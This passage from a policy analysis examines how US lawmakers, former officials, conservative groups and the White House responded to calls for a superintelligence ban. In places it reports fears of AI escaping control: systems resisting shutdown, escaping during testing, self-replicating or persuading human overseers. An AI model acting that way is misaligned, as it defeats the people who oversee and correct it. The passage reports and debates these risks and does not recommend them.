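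The foreign-policy clause would commit the United States to seek international agreements, coordination with allies, and measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements, which Casar compared to those of the Cold War in an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. This clause is the most likely to appeal to hawks because they already support export controls.

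But under the bill, the United States would pause first and negotiate afterwards, as Barnett and Scher have suggested it could. By ControlAI's standard, much of the bill is unilateral disarmament, because it would restrict precursors before China had agreed to do the same. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulating companies, but it doesn't address senators' worries about China.

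Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI declined to endorse the bill, though he was sympathetic to its concerns. Three weeks before its introduction, he had called for Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal on AI. He credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach" than their ban.

### Security in the text, oligarchs in the speeches

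The sponsors' press release opens by promising to stop "oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control, although the bill's definition could pass for the work of defense officials. Sen. Bernie Sanders says that a handful of technology executives should not write their own rules, and he wants the future out of the hands of "Big Tech oligarchs" in the earlier release from his office. Casar comes closer to the security framing there, warning that superintelligence could risk "the security, freedom, and lives of Americans", but in his next sentence he complains that AI is less regulated than the average food truck.

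The two themes are logically compatible, and ControlAI's warning about an enemy from within combines them, but they appeal to different political audiences. Progressives who hear attacks on oligarchs see the bill as part of their wider fight against corporate power, and a Republican may see it the same way and vote against it.

That Republican may not be typical. Josh Hawley of Missouri has worked with Democrats to make AI developers liable for harm, so distrust of the industry can cross party lines too. It is therefore unclear whether Sanders would gain Republican votes by talking less about oligarchs and more about sovereignty, and doing so might make his own supporters less enthusiastic. No hawk has yet been the lead sponsor of a ban.

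The bill is the strongest support a halt has had in Congress, but it is weak evidence that the security framing works. Sanders and Casar accept the premises of the security argument but campaign mainly on human survival and corporate power. They were also already among the most progressive members of Congress when they took up the issue. The AI company employees who endorsed the bill didn't emphasize national security either. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the present path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity".

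Khanna is perhaps the most interesting supporter, because he is sponsoring a superintelligence ban and has become the senior Democrat on the House's China committee. On the day the bill appeared, he called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Such an agreement would not mean trusting Beijing, but it would be less than a mutual halt. Khanna is also a progressive whose views on AI owe at least as much to his distrust of the companies as to concerns about national security.

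### Bills with Republican support

Republicans have been more willing to sponsor bills that deal with loss of control without banning anything. The main proposals differ in who could stop a project and when:

| Bill | Lead sponsor or sponsors | Main requirement | Power to stop AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | No superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI | Automatic |
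| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R) | Audits, incident reports and safety assessments | The Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D) | A working means of shutdown | The Homeland Security Secretary, after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Federal testing of the most powerful models | No deployment by developers who don't comply |
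| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Liability for hacking by AI agents | None |

Hawley's testing bill uses the language of national security more directly than the Sanders–Casar campaign does. According to Congress Docket's summary, the bill's opening section lists significant risks to national security, public safety, competitiveness, civil liberties and jobs. The Energy Department, which also looks after the country's nuclear weapons, would have 90 days to set up a program to test advanced systems. A developer that refused to comply could not deploy its model and, according to the bill's text at congress.wiki, would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. The department would also have to give Congress options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise.

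Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that bill on September 29, 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) records no action after its referral to the Commerce Committee the same day. Hawley later called it "pretty modest" and said that the country needed something to track the national security risks, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. A conservative Republican has therefore put superintelligence into a bill and defended the bill on security grounds. But the bill would leave companies free to build superintelligence while the government studied the problem, and a government that learned how powerful the system was might choose to take it over instead of stopping it.

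The FRONTIER Act, which has 11 cosponsors from both parties, could interfere with development more directly. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's work on a frontier model, including use inside the company, after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This could matter a great deal for superintelligence, because a dangerous system might escape before anyone released it. But the secretary would have to recognize the danger in time and act against a company that was probably promising to beat China. An advocate of a halt would say that nobody can rely on either. Obernolte could answer that a power to stop one dangerous project is easier to justify than a ban on thousands of harmless ones.

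Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. That ability is useful only if shutdown works, and advocates of a halt expect a superintelligence to prevent its own shutdown, so the two proposals rest on nearly opposite premises. Advocates see some progress when a member sponsors the bill, because the member has accepted that AI might need to be stopped suddenly. But the member may also conclude that the problem has an engineering solution.

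Congress can also mention loss of control without requiring anybody to do anything. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026), from the California Democrat Brad Sherman, proposed that the House express the view that the government should work with AI companies on research to control systems' capacity for self-preservation and self-replication. The proposal had no money or penalties attached. Someone who wanted to race could easily have supported it, since the companies racing would do the research.

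None of these bills would impose a halt. They suggest that security language can currently unite Republicans and Democrats on testing, reporting and emergency powers, all of which are compatible with keeping an American lead. The one bill that would ban superintelligence relies on a different coalition. Advocates can hope that members who start with testing will move toward a ban as the evidence of danger grows, but members may equally decide that testing is enough.

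### What the new majority has promised

The day after the November election, Ansari wrote that Democrats should put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of their agenda "on day 1". Casar reposted her message the next day with the comment "Yes!", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable ones. Representative-elect William Lawrence, also of Michigan, called for a pause during his campaign. With Sanders and Khanna, at least five sitting or newly elected legislators have publicly supported a ban.

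Khanna is also planning his own bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban AI capable of improving itself until the government had put safeguards in place. In Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, he distinguishes the danger of losing control of AI from the danger of misuse and says Congress should take both seriously. Under the bill, a new agency would have auditors inside every frontier laboratory, and employees who disabled safeguards could face criminal charges. The temporary ban would be narrower than the Sanders–Casar pause but potentially almost as effective, because it would apply to the step that many people expect to lead to superintelligence.

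The likely chairs of the important committees have promised less. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to lead the Commerce Committee, proposes enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release, and prompt reporting of incidents such as loss of control over agents and unsafe self-improvement. Mark Warner of Virginia, who may chair the Intelligence Committee, wants the government to test and verify models. The Sanders–Casar bill will at least no longer be before a committee led by Cruz, but Cantwell prefers guardrails to a ban, as most voters did when the AI Policy Institute offered them that choice.

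Lawmakers, aides and advocates expect a flood of AI bills in January, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). But a month after the election, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. The leading proposals were safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reports, transparency rules and kill switches. AP mentioned the superintelligence ban separately, as Sanders's proposal. He had told the Senate that week that AI development should count as a national emergency.

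The same article describes a week when Congress was preoccupied with China and AI for another reason. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just answered questions at two hearings about an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, which might have allowed advanced chips to reach Beijing. Elizabeth Warren said that Congress had to pass laws "to protect our nation" because executives like Huang could not be trusted. She appealed to both national security and distrust of technology billionaires, much as the Sanders–Casar bill does, but the threat she had in mind was China obtaining American chips. Most members who hear that AI is a security problem will probably think of that threat first.

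Even a united Democratic Party could not pass a ban alone. With 56 senators and 259 representatives, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, an override would take 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. The Republicans most open to AI legislation have so far asked for other measures. Andrew Garbarino of New York told MeriTalk that the parties should work together to protect Americans and sustain American leadership, and wanted defenders to use advanced AI to find weaknesses before adversaries did.

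China isn't the only reason for Republican resistance. AP reports that Trump also sees the industry as driving the stock market, and Speaker Johnson says that members of Congress know less about the technology than the companies do. Even a treaty with perfect inspections would address neither concern. But some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI down, according to AP. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged strong legislation much more likely after the election. Democrats will also control hearings and subpoenas, which the president cannot veto. They could question AI executives under oath about whether anyone knows how to control a superintelligence, which would give the advocates' first premise more attention than 100 private briefings.

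A new group called Irreplaceable has begun a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. That movement sought a mutual and verifiable freeze with the Soviet Union. The Democratic House passed a resolution supporting one in 1983, but the Senate did not, and President Reagan opposed it. A similar House vote on superintelligence, even a nonbinding one, would show more support in Congress than anything so far. The Sanders–Casar bill expires with the present Congress in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and ask colleagues to cosponsor it.

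## Former security officials, conservative groups and the White House

No China hawk in Congress has led an effort to ban superintelligence. Outside Congress, a few former senior national security officials have publicly called for a ban, as have some of President Trump's best-known supporters.

### What former officials signed

The most senior of the former officials is Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Fortune (2025) named him among more than 1,000 people who had signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* when the Future of Life Institute released it on October 22, 2025. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, and Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who told Congress about the two races.

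All four have left government. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the organizers, lists Wolfsthal's title on the council but omits that he held it years ago, so a hurried reader might think he is still an official.

The sentence they signed does not mention national security, China or a treaty. The Future of Life Institute's introduction to the statement lists national security among worries ranging from economic obsolescence to human extinction.

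Hardin also quotes some of the signatories. Wolfsthal called artificial general intelligence "a common challenge for all of humanity" and said that nobody should unleash it until developers know it cannot escape human control. Beall warned that superintelligence without proper safeguards could be "power without moral restraint". Both men wrote about humanity and morality, which is closer to the cooperation framing than to an argument about American sovereignty. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, by contrast, said he wanted AI tools that would "strengthen national security".

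Hardin includes no explanation from Mullen or Rice. An advocate can truthfully tell a senator that Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wants a prohibition, but would be guessing about his reasons.

Signatories also read the text differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The text does call for a prohibition with no end date, which makes it a halt. But someone who expects scientists to solve the safety problem soon could sign it believing the delay would be short.

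Rice also signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which a coalition of religious, labor, conservative and progressive groups issued in March 2026. One of its principles repeats the October demand almost word for word. Another would forbid AI systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves without human help, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. A defense official might find the second principle more useful, because it would apply to systems well short of superintelligence. More than 900 people and 313 organizations have endorsed the declaration. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, identifies only Rice among the signatories as a former national security official.

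Endorsing the declaration is weaker evidence of support for a halt than signing the October statement, because the declaration contains 33 principles, including some on chatbots for children and criminal penalties for executives. The American Federation of Teachers may have joined mainly because the declaration covers chatbots. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the country's largest labor federation, said it supported "the spirit" of the principles and attached its own statement about jobs.

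None of these endorsements counts as political progress, since the people who gave them no longer hold office. Former officials can still make an idea respectable. In 2007 George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn, who had all held senior posts during the Cold War, called for a world free of nuclear weapons. President Obama adopted the goal two years later, but the United States still has thousands of nuclear warheads.

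### Officials still in office

Neither of Hardin's announcements names a serving American defense or intelligence official. Their absence is poor evidence of what they privately think, because a general who signed would be publicly contradicting the commander in chief.

In September, after the heads of three AI companies called for a slower pace, the Defense Department posted a graphic on X that promoted "AI-First" and promised "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to the Los Angeles Times. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members have funded or done research on AI's dangers. The department was suggesting that people worried about AI hold an ideology at odds with loyalty to their country.

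The post is discouraging for advocates of the security framing, even though it was not a policy and its picture looked AI-generated. They had hoped that the armed forces would be among their most receptive audiences. They say that patriots should fear superintelligence, but the Pentagon had already linked patriotism to the opposing position. The slogan does not address whether the Pentagon could control a superintelligence.

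On the day in September when Trump called the danger a hoax, China's spy chief issued what the Los Angeles Times called a rare warning that AI development could put the Communist Party's control of the country at risk. His warning came closer to the advocates' premise that a powerful AI system endangers the state that hosts it. But the threat could also come from dissidents or foreign agents who use AI, and a government worried about them might respond with more censorship instead of a halt.

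### Humans First and the conservative version

Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck supported both the statement and the declaration. CBS News reported that the organizers of the October statement included them to appeal to Trump's movement. Two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, also backed both documents. Moore called superintelligent machines unnecessary and "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", a religious conservative argument for a ban that does not depend on China.

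Humans First, which began as an alliance of left and right, has tried harder than any other group to turn this feeling into policy. In March 2026 it gathered a few dozen New Yorkers in a church hall. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* describes Joe Allen, an associate of Bannon's, sharing the event with an organizer who had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump. A month later Humans First announced that it was an organization of "grassroots conservatives" fighting for an America First AI policy. Its new leader was Amy Kremer, a veteran of the Tea Party.

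In May the group organized a letter to Trump from more than 60 of his allies, including Bannon. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* quotes them as saying that America First means "American strength, American security, and the protection of our people first". They complained of "unelected elites" who experiment on the public. Like ControlAI's warning of an enemy within, the letter combined an appeal to national security with distrust of technology companies.

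But the signatories asked for much less than ControlAI does. They wanted the executive branch to review the most powerful models before companies released them. According to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*, they listed threats to critical infrastructure, the financial system, elections and biosecurity, and wanted America to lead the world in AI innovation. Bannon called mandatory testing and government approval a "must".

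A company could comply with such a rule and still build a superintelligence, as long as it did not release the system. The rule might also take effect too late, since a system can escape during testing, as OpenAI's agents did. Bannon had already endorsed a prohibition twice, so he may regard testing as a first step, but other signatories may want only testing.

Humans First followed the letter in October with a platform called "America First AI Policy". *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) describes the group as advocating stronger guardrails. The headline mentions neither a halt nor a treaty, which suggests that neither is a leading demand, though the platform may still include them.

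The two proposals in the headline, export controls and visa restrictions, fit easily with the race argument. Export controls slow China and leave American companies free to continue. Visa restrictions might keep foreign spies out of American laboratories or protect jobs for Americans, depending on their terms. They might also slow American research a little, since many leading AI scientists were born abroad. The United States could adopt both measures without China's agreement, which a treaty would require. This may explain why a group that wants to stay close to Trump would start with them.

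Humans First shows that conservatives can call AI a danger to the nation without being disloyal to the president. But its example is less helpful to advocates of a halt, because its security language has grown stronger while its best-known requests are still compatible with building superintelligence. Its origins also leave it open to the accusation in the Pentagon's slogan.

### The campaign to win over Trump

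Another group, Guerreschi's Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, has directly sought a treaty. It takes its name from the 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected that plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working.

Guerreschi wants Trump and Xi to lead a treaty that would reliably prevent superintelligence and the worst misuse of AI, and would reduce the concentration of power and wealth. He hopes to reach Trump through about a dozen people, among them Vice President JD Vance, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, the investor Peter Thiel and Bannon. The coalition has compiled more than 350 pages on how to persuade them, including psychological profiles based on over 500 articles and videos. It made a "persuasion tour" of the United States in October 2025 and planned to visit Washington the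 following February.

The arguments aimed at Trump are partly about national security. Guerreschi says a treaty would preserve American economic leadership and prevent Chinese dominance. The personal arguments are that Trump could protect his own family from the danger, earn a legacy "worth 100 Nobel Peace Prizes", and finish what Truman started with the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations on the day Trump was born.

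A pitch designed for the president has the advantage that he can order negotiations without a vote in Congress. But Xi would have to co-lead a treaty that Guerreschi recommends to Americans as a way to prevent Chinese dominance. The coalition's members also include a working group of the World Federalist Movement, which has promoted world government since 1947, an awkward ally when lobbying a president who denounces globalism. One of the coalition's advisers was chief cryptologist of the National Security Agency, but he too is now a former official.

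There is little sign that the campaign reached its target. In his fundraising appeal, Guerreschi asks readers for introductions to people in Trump's circle, which suggests that he had few contacts there. The coalition had raised $60,000 in total and was spending about $7,500 a month.

### The White House from September to November

Trump's public position changed considerably, though not steadily, in the autumn of 2026. On September 14 he wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a HOAX". He said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. He also warned traitors and leakers to beware. This was also a security argument, but he treated the people who raised the alarm as the threat, on the grounds that they were helping Beijing.

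Trump spoke to the United Nations General Assembly on September 22. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reports that leaders of more than 20 countries had called for binding safety measures on advanced AI shortly before the speech. Neither the United States nor China had joined them. Trump said his country "totally rejects" any globalist scheme of control, and he compared people who fear AI with those who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that Altman and Dario Amodei were then on their way to the UN to ask for oversight.

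Advocates of a halt want to protect American sovereignty from superintelligence, whereas Trump was defending it against international institutions. He would see a treaty with foreign inspectors as a threat to that sovereignty.

Even in this speech, he allowed for some caution. RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes him as saying "we have to be careful" and promising that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely. He said law enforcement would rein things in if necessary, but his government would "encourage it, not rein it in".

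Meanwhile, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was negotiating with China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026), he said on September 21 that the two governments would set up a dialogue on AI, and that the United States wanted a system for the two to notify each other of problems. He also hoped for a shared vision of "common goals, and common threats", a phrase that belongs to the cooperation framing.

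Before meeting Xi on September 24, Trump posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence" "exactly where it is". He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Xi said in public remarks at the White House that AI should always remain under human control.

The White House announced the results late the next evening in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries had established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon. The two governments could therefore endorse a prohibition that required neither to give anything up, which is much easier than agreeing to halt their own work.

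The channel could eventually solve one problem with a halt by letting a government whose AI agents escaped explain that it was not cheating. But Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The channel would also work only if both sides answered, and China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) calls it a safety channel, but a line for reporting incidents does not limit what either country may build.

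The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that this had "nothing to do with competition". He said American laboratories had to keep their lead, which he called the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

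At a White House briefing the same day, Trump said that Xi liked the name "super intelligence" too. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said, and he announced that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details about what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

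The military agreement is almost as vague. It does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is also less new than it may seem, since Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent spoke only of military decisions, but the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting is broader. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the countries to work together so that "AI remains under human control".

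### How much of the security framing the White House adopted

In ten weeks, Trump went from calling the danger a hoax to saying the technology might be too powerful. The table compares his administration's public statements with the main elements of the security framing.

| Element | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| AI may be dangerous in itself | Takeover is "a HOAX", but "we have to be careful" | "It may be too super" |
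| Even the country that builds it may lose control | Absent | Absent |
| Limits must bind China too | No limits on either country | "Joint guardrails", with no terms |
| Checks that do not rely on trust | Absent | Absent |
| Competition continues outside the limits | The country that wins AI wins | The military agreement has "nothing to do with competition" |
| Nobody should build superintelligence | "Encourage it, not rein it in" | Absent |

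Like Beall and ControlAI in their appeals to hawks, Bessent took one matter out of the competition and left the rest in. But he set aside a use of AI, not the kind of system that the advocates want to set aside. Both countries could follow his rule and still race to build superintelligence, as long as a person approved every major attack.

Human approval would not offer much protection from a superintelligence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer with two minutes to check an attack plan can approve it without really controlling it. A superintelligence might also be far better than existing systems at persuading that officer, and it could do great harm without any military operation.

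The most important missing element is the claim that the builder would lose control. "Too super" could mean that, but it could also mean too useful to criminals or too disruptive. If Trump thinks the danger is misuse, he has reason to want guardrails but not a halt. At the summit in Shenzhen that week, he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and described AI as "almost completely good".

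Trump's statement that the guardrails would come from "the two of us" is more encouraging for advocates of a treaty, because he may object less to limits that two leaders agree on than to limits set by a global body. Guerreschi had counted on Trump's taste for personal deals. MIRI's draft agreement, which begins with the United States and China, would suit that taste better than a treaty negotiated at the UN, although it would still involve Chinese inspectors.

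None of this shows that advocates of a halt influenced the president. The phrase "human control" appears in their literature, but Xi also used it in front of Trump in September. Bessent, AI company leaders and many others were also asking for some kind of guardrails. Trump also had domestic reasons to change his tone. KJZZ reports that growing technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director, and that midterm voters in both parties had opposed building data centers without restraint. Better evidence would be an official crediting the advocates or repeating an argument particular to them, such as the claim that an American superintelligence would endanger the American government.

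By the same measures of traction used for Congress, the incident channel is the most substantial result because the governments agreed on a new procedure. However, this shows traction only for crisis management. In November, the "joint guardrails" still existed only in public statements.

### How hawks reacted

Trump's September speeches pleased many on the right. A columnist at RedState, a conservative site, compared data centers with dreadnoughts, the battleships that were a measure of national prestige before the First World War. His column listed at least 4,767 data centers in the United States and 376 supporting AI in China. The comparison gives the argument for an AI race only limited support, because the naval powers found their race so expensive that they agreed to limits in 1922. The columnist was also unsure what to think about a data center that might come to his own valley in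 Alaska.

Republican leaders in Congress were more divided. When House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium in September, he described the problem as national security "balanced with the immediate security of making sure the models are safe". He thus accepted that unsafe models were a security problem, though he gave more weight to China. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working with Democrats on a bill to address the worst risks, including the use of AI to develop biological weapons. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, a Trump ally, had joined Bernie Sanders in seeking legislation to contain AI's greatest dangers. None of them proposed to stop the development of superintelligence.

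David Sacks, who supported voluntary slowdowns, accused the AI companies of wanting an exemption from antitrust law so they could "form a cartel", and said product liability already gave them reason to be careful. A company that feared lawsuits might delay a dangerous release, but a lawsuit would be of little use after a strict loss of control.

The backlash after Shenzhen that KJZZ describes was about Nvidia. Critics attacked Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for their ties to Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive over the spying scandal. Trump responded that he wanted China to have only older chips and would accept selling it none. Hawks had good reason to focus on chips, because a decision about sales would take effect immediately, while nobody yet knew what the guardrails were. Their relative quiet about the guardrails is therefore not evidence that they would accept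 a treaty.

KJZZ describes Bessent as more hawkish toward China than Lutnick, who favored selling it American chips, yet Bessent arranged the dialogue and announced the military agreement. He may have had the same advantage that hawkish presidents had in the experiments on conciliation. He also limited the conciliation, and spent much of the same interview promising to maintain the chip restrictions.

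Alexandr Wang, a prominent hawk outside the government, went further. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and had once told Trump to win the "AI War". On November 22 he published an essay on losing control of AI. He wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He asked researchers to leave the "default path" but did not ask for a ban. Representative Yassamin Ansari reposted the essay and called for a ban.
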